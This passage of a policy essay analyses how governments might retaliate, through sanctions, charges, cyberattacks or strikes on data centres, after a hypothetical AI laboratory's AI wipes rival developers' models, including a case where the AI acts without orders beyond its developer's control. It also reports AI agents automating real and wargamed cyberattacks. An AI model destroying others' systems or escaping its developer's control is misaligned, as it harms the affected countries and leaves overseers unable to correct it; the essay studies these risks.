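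Russia responded the next day by expelling ten American diplomats and barring eight current and former officials. It also stopped American missions from employing Russians or citizens of third countries, according to OSW's *Russian countersanctions against the US* (2021). Some experts quoted in AP's *U.S. Expels Russian Diplomats, Imposes Sanctions For Hacking* thought the American measures were designed to prevent runaway escalation. Russia expelled the same number of diplomats, which suggests that it also wanted to avoid such escalation.

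Albania went further in 2022, although it had lost less. In July, a cyberattack on government systems forced it to suspend online public services. On 7 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Iran denied responsibility. According to the United States Institute of Peace, no country had ever broken off relations over a cyberattack before. Yet Rama said that every system was working again and that the attackers had not permanently wiped any data. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days after his announcement.

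The attacks continued. Three days after Rama's announcement, an Iranian-linked group called Homeland Justice targeted an Albanian police database, according to the Middle East Institute's *Iran's Balkan Front*. The Record's *Iran-linked cyberattack reportedly disrupts public services in Albania's capital* reports that the same group said it had wiped servers belonging to the city of Tirana in June 2025. In March 2026 it claimed an attack on parliament, as Arab News' *Iran-linked hackers claim cyberattack on Albanian parliament* (2026) reported. The group said it was punishing Albania for hosting an exiled Iranian opposition group, a grievance that expelling the embassy did not address.

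Accusations have not stopped Russia either. In July 2025, seven years after the NotPetya sanctions, NATO (2025) condemned Russian military intelligence for cyber operations against several allies and Ukraine. Estonia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had recently accused the agency. EU Cyber Direct's *All's Not Quiet on the Western Front*, written earlier that year, questioned whether naming and shaming had ever worked.

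These replies may have prevented further attacks, and none led to fighting, so they are a natural choice for a government that has to respond but does not want a war. But none of these victims had lost a strategic industry overnight, and Russia's and Iran's intelligence services had little abroad that sanctions could take away. An AI laboratory is more exposed because it has foreign customers and investors and needs chips from foreign factories. Its home state might be harder to punish, especially if it is the United States, whose currency and banks the victims use every day.

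### Tools that fit an attack on AI

Export bans could help keep the victims of the deletions from falling behind permanently, which is what they would fear most. While their developers train new models, the laboratory can use its lead to build a better one, and it will probably want more chips to do so. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to hold back Chinese AI, and a coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could impose similar restrictions on the laboratory's home state.

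China could not impose an effective chip ban on an American laboratory, but it dominates the processing of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. A mineral ban would be slow to affect a laboratory that already has its chips, and it would hurt many companies uninvolved in the deletions. With chips, the victims and the home state would be competing for the same factories' output, so the victims could press the manufacturers to supply them before the home state.

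Governments would have a security reason to ban the laboratory's products, since few would want to give network access to an AI that had just deleted its rivals. After the SolarWinds hack, the White House warned of the risks of using technology from companies that rely on staff or data storage in Russia. A ban would also prolong the victims' own losses, because after the deletions the laboratory would have the only frontier models left, and businesses that had lost theirs would want to buy access. Allied governments might condemn the laboratory but let their companies keep using it, in which case its revenue could rise.

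Victims could also freeze the laboratory's assets. When the United States sanctions someone, it blocks all of their property under American jurisdiction and forbids Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks that handle large transactions for them can lose access to American banks. Few other states could put as much pressure on a company based abroad.

Freezing money does not compensate the eleven developers, who might have to win a lawsuit before collecting any of it. Confiscating the home state's own reserves would be harder, because international law protects them and a countermeasure should be reversible. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, then argued for years about whether they could confiscate the money.

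#### Charges and extradition

Criminal charges have rarely put government hackers in prison. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks in 2020, but their governments were unlikely to hand them over. A laboratory's staff would have more to lose from charges because they have careers and perhaps families abroad, and an arrest warrant could confine them to their home country for life.

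Whether the home state would extradite them depends largely on who asked. The United States and China have no extradition treaty. Even close allies sometimes refuse. In 2012 the British government refused to extradite Gary McKinnon, whom the United States wanted to try for hacking its military computers, citing the risk that he would kill himself. Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that includes the United States and most of Europe, a member that refuses to extradite someone because he is its own citizen must consider prosecuting him itself if the other state asks. The two allied victims in the deletion case could probably rely on this treaty, but China and Russia have not joined it.

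#### The Security Council

The Security Council could order every UN member to impose sanctions on the home state, but a permanent member would veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. The General Assembly could condemn the deletions by a large majority but could not force anyone to act.

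The Council can do more against a home state that has neither a veto nor a protector. In 1992 it imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya did not give them up until 1999, and only for trial by Scottish judges at a specially arranged court in the Netherlands. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes, so the victims of a real operation probably could not obtain Council sanctions.

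### The home state and its own laboratory

The home state's prosecutors could use existing law in the deletion case. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage computers without authorisation, and erasing data counts as damage. The Act covers foreign computers if their use affects American commerce. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly caused a death, and the life sentence could apply in the chip case. The unordered case would be much harder to prosecute because nobody at the laboratory intended the damage.

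The same law exempts authorised intelligence work, so the laboratory's leaders might claim in their defence that officials had approved the operation. If the court held that part of the trial in secret, the victims would suspect that the claim was true.

Prosecution takes years, but the home state would need control of the AI within hours. A court order could let police seize the servers as evidence, but switching off a system that runs in several data centres would require help from people who understand it. The government might also want to use the AI to help the victims recover or for its own protection.

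In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with economic penalties in a dispute over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, reported that the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and to label the company a supply-chain risk. The label would effectively bar businesses that work with the military from using Anthropic's technology. The government normally reserves it for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

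The Pentagon also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence. The Biden administration had used it in 2023 to make AI developers disclose safety information. Nolan noted that forcing a company to supply a product would come closer to nationalisation.

Legal experts doubted that the law went that far. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, drew on an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein asked whether the government could demand a product that a company does not make, or only existing products on new terms. The act does not clearly grant the broader power. This objection would be weaker in the deletion case, because the government would be demanding an AI that already existed. Taking over the whole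 company would be more doubtful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war.

The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a useful system, and none of these threats followed an attack by Anthropic. A government with the same priorities might respond to the deletions by taking the laboratory's AI and using it, which is what the victims would fear.

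### What would convince the victims

To back up its denial in the deletion case, the home state would have to take steps that would be too expensive or risky for a guilty government. The table compares some of these steps.

| What the home state could do | What it would cost a government that had secretly approved the deletions |
|---|---|
| Arrest and prosecute the laboratory's leaders | Little, unless a defendant revealed the approval. |
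| Hand over the AI's instructions and logs | Little, if officials could edit them first. |
| Let foreign investigators question staff and examine the machines | A serious risk of exposure, and perhaps the loss of military secrets. |
| Compensate the developers | Billions of dollars, though a lasting lead in AI might be worth much more. |
| Shut down the surviving models, or share them with the victims | The lead that it had approved the operation to get. |

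The home state would have to arrest the laboratory's leaders, because leaving them free would look like approval of the operation. But the nuclear-armed rival would care more about who controlled the AI afterwards. Even if it fully believed the home state was innocent, it might refuse to accept a permanent disadvantage. The home state would therefore do more to prevent further retaliation by giving up its AI lead than by proving its innocence.

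The home state would also have to move quickly. If it sealed the laboratory on the first day and called the victims' leaders before hearing from them, those leaders would have some reason to think it was as surprised as they were. If it waited a month for legal advice, its officials would have had time to destroy evidence. The two allied victims could send investigators first, since they already share some secrets with the home state. The rival might take these investigators' findings more seriously because they would have a grievance of their own, but it could also suspect that the allies had agreed to protect a friend.

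An innocent government might want to keep the AI as well as its secrets. Its generals would point out that a nuclear power might be about to retaliate and that the laboratory's AI could help defend the country. The people facing prison might be the only ones who could keep the AI under control. Some ministers and voters might also think the laboratory had been right about the danger.

The home state would also be tempted to keep the AI for its commercial and military value. It would not have asked for its new lead in AI, but that lead would shrink within a year if it did nothing. Officials could tell themselves that giving up the models would not bring back the ones that were lost. They could then prosecute a few executives and pay some compensation, but keep the AI.

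A temporary shutdown might be easier to accept. The home state could switch off the laboratory's frontier models until developers in the other countries had trained new ones, and let foreign observers watch the idle data centres. It would lose the lead the deletions had given it but keep its chips, staff and models. The observers could confirm that those machines were off, but could not rule out that someone was running copied weights elsewhere.

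## Retaliation by cyberattack, and the line between cyber and armed force

If hackers shut down a country's AI industry, its government could send its own hackers after the attacker. This could do more damage than sanctions, and it looks less dangerous than firing missiles. The actual danger depends on whether a conflict fought with cyberattacks would stay short of armed force. Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), note that studies of real conflicts, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. But no real cyberattack has yet cost a country its place in a technology that its leaders expected to decide the balance of power.

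### Why the exchange might stay in cyberspace

Most cyberattacks do repairable damage. Staff can often restore the systems from backups within days or weeks, without having to rebuild the data centre as they would after a bombing, so leaders have less to avenge. The attacker can also stop the disruption as a concession, which gives both sides something to bargain over.

Secrecy also helps prevent escalation. If the public doesn't know about an attack, the government can respond quietly or let it pass without looking weak. Lonergan's *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* argues that secrecy and deniability give tempers time to cool. It adds that intruders may be reluctant to attack, because an attack usually reveals how they got in and could cut off the valuable intelligence they are collecting.

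A government that isn't sure who attacked it will also usually wait before retaliating. Even a government that is sure can keep quiet, since the Council on Foreign Relations points out that naming the attacker is a political decision as well as a technical one.

Leaders sometimes use cyberattacks rather than armed force. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes, called them off, and had the military attack Iranian computer systems instead. Nobody died, and the two countries did not go to war over the drone.

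### How the line could break

The same cyber capabilities can calm one crisis and worsen another. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis describe four mechanisms in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). In "Pressure Release," a cyberattack takes the place of something worse, as it did in June 2019. A cyberattack can also be the "Spark" that starts a new crisis, or do so much harm that the victim "Pull[s] Out the Big Guns" and responds with armed force. In the "Escalation Inversion," war already seems likely, and the secrecy and surprise that made cyberattacks a safe outlet in calmer times tempt each side to strike first.

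Preparing for a cyberattack can also be dangerous. Hackers usually have to break into a network long before they can disable it, and the intrusion looks much the same to the defender whether they came to spy or to attack. Buchanan and Cunningham worry that a state could mistake espionage for preparation and strike first, with cyber or conventional weapons. This could easily happen after the operation, because the victim's hackers would be exploring the home state's power grid and ports to give their leaders options, and the home state's defenders would be watching for such intrusions.

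Damage may also be less reversible than the planners expected. If retaliatory malware spread to hospitals, as NotPetya did, and patients died, the home state would be responding to deaths that the retaliating state did not intend.

### What Iran did after Stuxnet

Iran's response to Stuxnet is the best precedent for retaliation, because Stuxnet was a secret computer attack on a program that Iran's leaders considered vital. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Iranian hackers later carried out destructive and disruptive cyberattacks, but Iran did not respond with armed force.

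From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which kept customers from reaching their accounts. In 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks, counting 46 victims, most of them in finance, and putting the cost at tens of millions of dollars. In August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, though oil production continued.

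How much of this was retaliation for Stuxnet is disputed. The group that claimed the bank attacks said it was protesting against an American-made video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. Sanctions are a more convincing motive, since the international payments network SWIFT had cut off Iranian banks in March 2012. Shamoon looks more like a reply to an attack in April 2012, when somebody wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry. A leaked 2013 memo from the US National Security Agency described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, a phrase that could cover Stuxnet, the sanctions or both. The memo connected Shamoon to the attack on Iran's oil industry and noted how well Iran learned from others.

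If the memo is right, Iran did retaliate, but late and against different targets. It hit banks and an oil company, which it could reach, and left American and Israeli nuclear facilities alone. Iran may have shown this restraint because it respected a line between cyberattacks and armed force, or because it knew it would lose a war. A nuclear-armed victim would have less reason to fear an invasion, so it might be less restrained.

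A clearer case of retaliation in kind came later, between Iran and Israel. In April 2020 hackers tried to tamper with Israeli water facilities, and in May a computer failure halted traffic at a large Iranian port. Officials quoted in the press blamed Iran for the first attack and described the second as Israel's reply. Neither side responded to these incidents with armed force.

The usual counterexample is an Israeli air strike of May 2019. Israel's military said it had blocked a cyberattack by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, and had then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Commentators called it the first immediate armed response to a cyberattack. But Palestinian groups fired hundreds of rockets at Israel that weekend, and Israel was already bombing targets across Gaza, so the strike did not turn a cyber conflict into an armed one. The United States was likewise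 already at war with Islamic State when an American drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, one of the group's hackers, in Syria in 2015. These cases show that states will bomb hackers they are already at war with, but neither group could have retaliated with anything like the forces of a nuclear power.

### Experiments on the firebreak

Experimenters can isolate the influence of the weapon by changing one feature of an invented attack and keeping the rest constant, which is not possible with a few real incidents. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) describe the underlying dispute as "effects-based vs. means-based". If only effects matter, a cyberattack that kills ten people should provoke the same reply as a bomb that kills ten, but if the means also matter, the cyberattack should provoke a weaker one.

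In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans' support for retaliation depends on the means of attack. They described cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks with matching effects to different respondents. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it was as serious as the others.

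Deaths may weaken that reluctance. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed invented television reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation. The public might therefore tolerate a mild response in the deletion case and demand a harsher one in the chip case. But losing every leading AI company in the country is not much like the attacks in these surveys, and ministers must consider consequences that respondents can ignore.

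Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano combined surveys with crisis simulations. Their participants came from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to C4ISRNET's *Why more research is needed to craft good cyber policy* (2020). In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), they concluded that cyber operations offer "a valuable escalatory offramp" rather than push leaders toward military force. In a later experimental wargame, Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, studied how players react when a cyberattack sets off a crisis and, separately, how they act when they can respond with a cyberattack. They argue that having a cyber option relieves the pressure to escalate.

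A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, accepts the data behind the 2019 paper but rejects part of the conclusion. It says the claim that cyber operations calm a military crisis is an extrapolation, because the simulations and surveys were not designed to test it. The objection is fair, since people may choose a cyber option because it seems mild, but their choice doesn't show how the other side will react. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that nobody has experience of such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

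Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came closer to that situation with a wargame for 580 players. Teams ran a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some had a cyber exploit, a hidden way to interfere with the rival's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of the exploit created no immediate pressure on vulnerable teams to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them, contrary to what many theorists had expected. The greater danger came from the teams that held an exploit, which became overconfident and waged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's forces. Vulnerable teams were drawn to delegating launch decisions in advance or automating them, which makes an accident more likely.

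For the operation, this means that some of the worry should be about the attacker rather than the victim. A state that owns the only frontier AI has something like an exploit against everyone else, and its leaders may overestimate their ability to control a conflict.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether threats can prevent cyberattacks. It analyses 394 games of the wargame Tantalus, with 1,090 players in all. Each player chose an action, then heard the other players' threats and could change the plan before carrying it out. This let the researchers see when a threat had prevented an attack, which is almost impossible in real life. Players who had planned a cyberattack backed down about as often as players who had planned a conventional one. But threats to retaliate by cyberattack led fewer players to change their plans than nuclear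 threats did. Players also seldom tried to deter cyberattacks, apparently because they thought them inevitable.

If real governments behave similarly, a victim that wanted to prevent a second operation should clearly warn against one, and should not limit its threat to hacking. Threatening armed force can keep the peace, but if the threat fails, the government must either back down or be the one to escalate from cyber operations to armed force.

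### "Are we at war?"

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held three wargames in which cyberattacks killed Americans. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played the president's cabinet. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, reports the results. At the end of each game, the researchers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

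| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Blackouts in major cities in winter | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago | Breach of the Hoover Dam |
| Deaths | A handful, indirectly | Tens | Thousands |
| Confidence about the attacker | Very low | Low | High |
| What else was happening | A renewed offensive in Ukraine | A quarantine of Taiwan and disrupted US military communications | Renewed fighting in the Middle East |
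| Players who said "yes, at war" | 6 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 9 |
| Armed response | Limited moves, such as sending troops to Poland, which some opposed | Mobilisation to help Taiwan | Immediate calls for military strikes |

The players' answers about whether the country was at war did not closely match their responses. Most players in the Russia game thought it was at war, yet they did not want to attack Russia. They were unsure who was responsible, and they kept mentioning the risk of a third world war. In the Iran game, the players were confident of winning, and some discussed overthrowing the government. The players held back most when they faced a nuclear power, whatever they called the situation.

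The China result needs careful interpretation. According to Harding and colleagues, the players seemed to regard the quarantine, the disrupted communications and the poisoning as enough for war only in combination. The players also focused mostly on Taiwan, which comes up 50 times in the transcript, compared with 11 times for Chicago. An operation against AI during a crisis over Taiwan would probably look like an opening move in that crisis, even if a private laboratory had chosen the date for unrelated reasons.

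Players in all three games wanted at least some cyber retaliation, but hardly anybody thought it would be enough. One complained that the public would never see a covert response and that people needed something "visual". Others asked why the military had no suitable cyberattack ready. Players with expertise explained that the tools are hard to build and that a response against Russian infrastructure would take weeks. In the China game, the group worried that attacking infrastructure inside China would lead straight to fighting, although the United States had just suffered such an attack.

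Most players also said that the attacker's intent did not matter. One in the Iran game cared only about results and about changing Iran's calculation of risk. That attitude would weaken the home state's defense in the unordered case, which would rely on the claim that nobody meant to delete anything. But the players were reacting to deaths and to suspected governments, and they might have cared more about intent if the suspect had been a company's AI.

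Harding and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from three games. The number of deaths, the strength of the enemy and the quality of the evidence all changed at once between games, and they would like to run 30 to 40 more to separate the effects. The chip case, with fourteen deaths across several countries, would fall somewhere near the Russia and China games. None of the three games is a good match for the deletion case, because it has no deaths.

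### When AI runs the attack

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives a reason to doubt that the restraint researchers have recorded will last. He argues that cyberattacks have seldom changed a country's strategic position because attackers could not predict the effects well, had to work around heavy secrecy rules and never had enough experts. AI agents mainly relieve the shortage of experts. If he is right, governments may have held back from armed force partly because past attacks were too weak to justify a war.

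In November 2025, Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against roughly thirty targets and had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to Threat Beat's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The campaign did not aim to destroy an industry. The think tank CNAS (2025) thought that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned that full automation could bring attacks at machine speed.

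The speed of an AI cyberattack could weaken the firebreak between cyber and armed force by leaving governments less time to hold back. In the CSIS games, doubt about who had attacked gave players a reason to wait. But a government that waited while an AI broke into one ministry after another could lose systems it needed. It might put an AI in charge of its defences and authorise it to counterattack, and the two AIs could then exchange several rounds of attacks before any minister had decided to escalate. However, AI may make it faster to trace an intrusion, which would let a government retaliate against the right party.

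In a newer CSIS exercise, held on 21 July 2026, members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks during an invented Taiwan crisis against an AI agent that played China. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how it first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, then turned to the companies that supply the ports' software, and finally attacked the data that logistics programs use to make decisions. Each time it targeted whatever the Americans had left exposed. It caused delay and uncertainty without much permanent damage, which fits the idea that cyber conflict can stay limited. But both sides were allocating tokens to attack and defence, and the Americans' moves were defensive, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have hit back with missiles.

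Few exercises put the players on the weaker side of an AI gap, where the victims of the operation would be. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes European officials practising their response to a crisis in which criminals exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. RAND's "Cyber Surprise", from the same series as the Robot Insurgency exercise, is closer to the victims' situation because its American players face a Chinese lead in AI-enabled hacking. But those players still have their own AI companies and can hope to catch up, while a victim of the deletions would first have to rebuild what it had lost.

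### A secret reply in the quiet case

The quiet case suits retaliation in kind. The victim's other laboratories and its hackers can still work, and its government could retaliate secretly without publishing its proof. It could degrade a training run in the attacker's country for a few months and then stop.

In a simple economic model, both sides end up sabotaging each other. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In the one-round version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, the outcome neither side can improve on by changing course alone. The result depends on payoffs the modeller chose,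 but it explains why sabotage could become a habit between two governments that would both prefer to avoid it.

Sabotage can't serve as a signal if the attacking government doesn't notice it, so the victim would have to tell that government privately that the bad training run was a response. The government would then know to look for the intruders, and the victim would lose access to the systems it had broken into.

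After discovering that a foreign AI had been inside one laboratory for eight months, the victim's security services would also search power stations and military networks, where they would probably find other foreign intruders. Most might be ordinary spies, but after such a shock officials would be inclined to mistake them for the next stage of an attack, an error that Buchanan and Cunningham describe. The defence ministry would also have to check whether it was already using models from the sabotaged laboratory and, if so, decide whether it could trust them.

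Even so, the exchange would probably stay secret and in cyberspace unless somebody leaked it. After a leak, a government that had been willing to reply quietly might have to respond publicly.

### The deletion case, when the victim has lost its own AI

In the deletion case, the fairest cyber reply would be to erase the laboratory's own models. This would hit the party that carried out the attack, kill nobody and remove the lead that the victims fear most. It is also the reply least likely to succeed, because the laboratory owns an AI that got past the security of eleven developers in one night, and its staff will have expected someone to try the same on them. Even if the models were erased, the laboratory could restore them from a single offline copy of the weights.

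The deletions would weaken the victim's hackers. If they had come to rely on frontier models to find flaws and run many intrusions at once, they would again face the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, and training people takes longer than training a model. They would still have their own skills, finished tools and openly published models that other people had saved. A cautious cyber command might also have kept a frontier model on an isolated network, where the laboratory's AI could not reach it.

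Their most valuable asset would be access they had gained earlier, such as a hidden foothold in the home state's ports or banks. The home state could take over the laboratory's AI and use it to hunt for intruders, so the victim's commanders would tell their leaders to use the footholds within days or expect to lose them. The victim would then be under pressure to attack the home state before it could tell whether that state was to blame. After one day, it would know only that a well-known laboratory abroad had lost nothing.

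Waiting would often be the better choice. Attacking the ports would not bring the models back, and it would turn a possible partner into an enemy if the home state was innocent. The CSIS players' caution toward nuclear powers suggests that many officials would recognize this risk and the lack of benefit. The two allied victims have even less reason to rush, since the home state's police could do more to the laboratory than their hackers could.

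If the rival started a cyber exchange, the home state would have strong reason to keep the conflict in cyberspace, because the home state would have the only frontier AI. It could block most attacks and answer the rest. The rival would be certain to lose if it refrained from armed force. In the conflicts researchers have studied, the weaker side usually had even worse prospects in a war than in cyberspace. Here the rival's missiles and aircraft would still work, so its prospects would look better in an armed conflict.

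## Armed strikes on data centres and the reasons for making them

A victim state that retaliated with missiles or aircraft would probably consider striking the data centres where the attacker's AI runs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes data centres as expensive to hide and often physically vulnerable. A government might bomb one for several reasons, and its reason would affect what it hit, how soon it acted and whether it could accept a milder alternative.

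### Punishing, deterring or disabling the attacker

A government might strike to punish the attacker. In the chip case people have died, and the public would want those responsible punished. The strike could hit anything the attacker valued, and it would not be urgent. The government could also get much of what it wanted from trials, sanctions and compensation. The right of self-defence does not cover punishment, so the government's allies would be unlikely to help it bomb anyone for this reason alone.

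The victim state might instead want to restore deterrence. If it does nothing after losing its AI industry, the attacker may conclude that it can do the same again, and so may other states. To deter them, a strike has to be public and has to harm the attacker more than the operation benefited it, but it need not destroy the AI. The victim could even warn people to leave the building first. In the deletion case, losing a building might not discourage the laboratory's leaders, because they risked prison to prevent what they saw as a catastrophe. The laboratory's home state would be easier to frighten, but it may have had no part in the operation.

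The most dangerous motive for a strike is to disable the AI before it acts again. If the victim bombs nine data centres but misses a tenth that holds a copy of the weights, it will have started a war and will still face the same AI. It would therefore want to strike early, without warning and in many places at once, which the home state could easily mistake for the start of an all-out attack.

| Motive | What the strike has to do | How urgent it is | What might replace it |
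|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Hurt the people responsible | Not urgent | Trials, sanctions, compensation |
| Restoring deterrence | Visibly cost the attacker more than it gained | Weeks or months | Heavy sanctions and a believable threat against a second operation |
| Disabling the AI | Stop every machine that could run it | Hours or days | A shutdown that the victim can check |

If the AI deleted the models without orders, the first two motives are weaker and the third is stronger. A bombing could punish only carelessness, though it might make other laboratories more careful. The AI looks even more dangerous because its developer has lost control of it. But it also threatens its home state, whose police can reach the machines more safely than a foreign air force can. If the police switched everything off within hours and let the victim watch, the victim would have little reason left to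 bomb.

### Why a promise would not be enough

In the deletion and chip cases, the home state could promise that nobody would use the laboratory's AI against the victims again. Even if the promise were sincere, the victims might still prefer to fight. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, a central concept in the theory of preventive war.

War destroys things both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. James Fearon argued in the 1990s that they may still fail if one of them is growing stronger, because the other knows that its rival will later be able to demand more and that no court can hold the rival to its earlier promise.

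Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war that would leave each of them 10 worse off, so each expects 40 from fighting. Both would prefer a split of 55 for the attacker and 45 for the victim. But within a year, the attacker's AI will raise its chance of winning to 90%. The attacker could then expect 80 from a war, and the victim nothing. The attacker would insist on at least 80, whatever it had agreed to before, leaving the victim with 20 or less. The victim therefore does better by fighting now for its expected 40, even though both sides know of a split they would prefer to war.

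The operation makes this problem worse because the attacker has just shown that it will use an advantage to cripple its competitors. It also can't easily give up that advantage in a way others can verify, because somebody can copy the model weights. Any new promise would come from people who had already acted in a way nobody expected.

A temporary shutdown of the laboratory's frontier models would help by slowing the shift in power, leaving the home state with less of an advantage to abuse. In the deletion case, the victims might no longer be tempted to strike if they believed the shutdown would last until they had retrained their models. In the chip case, the gap would last for years, and the home state could keep its promise for a year and then break it.

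### When RAND expects preventive attacks

Two RAND researchers have studied how strong such pressures might be. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to get the benefits of AGI for themselves or deny them to a rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes four variables from a later version of the paper in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025):

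- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well different ways of preventing it would work;
- how much those ways would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash think that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Estimates of the odds vary widely, with Burdette and Demelash near the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, near the high end.

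The RAND finding fits the attacker better than the victim. The laboratory in the deletion case attacks others to be the only one with frontier AI. A victim that bombed it would be trying to break that monopoly, which RAND considers a less likely reason for a strike. But RAND was assessing a race in which nobody had yet carried out such an operation. Afterward, the victims would expect a larger shift in power and have better reason to think conflict was inevitable. The attacker would also be in the position that worries RAND more, because whoever controlled the laboratory's AI could be tempted to strike the victims again as soon as they began to retrain their models.

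Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies in an AI race. Its developers found that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". Players risk nothing by choosing war in a game, and "sometimes" could mean a small share of the games. Still, a state whose AI program had been attacked would be considering the same use of force.

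### What leaders believe about AI

RAND thinks a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the changes to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark concludes from this that experts who persuade politicians to take powerful AI seriously may also be making war more likely.

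*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about the race itself. A government might race to superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage. But if its rivals also believe that winning would give it that advantage, and they put their survival first, they have a strong reason to attack it before it wins.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon argues in the same collection that even a state with enormous economic and military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. If he is right, a nuclear-armed victim of the operation has less to fear from the attacker than it may think,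 but by Mueller's reasoning, mistaken fear could still lead it to strike back.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) gives another reason for calm. A state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military capabilities and influence, which could sometimes be unworkable. The AI would have to do valuable jobs at a cost that made it better than the alternatives.

RAND saw how much such judgements matter in six runs of "Two Moonshots", an exercise from the same series as Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, players advising the American president learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for the government's direct support because it had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI.

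*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players given the same facts favoured different responses. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow Chinese AI or speed up their own country's, while those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.

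The players also had to decide whether claims about AI were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. After the operation, nobody would doubt that the attacker's AI was powerful. A minister who had thought of AI as an office tool would have watched it destroy an industry overnight, and a frightened government might not ask whether the same AI could also defeat an army.

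### A worked example

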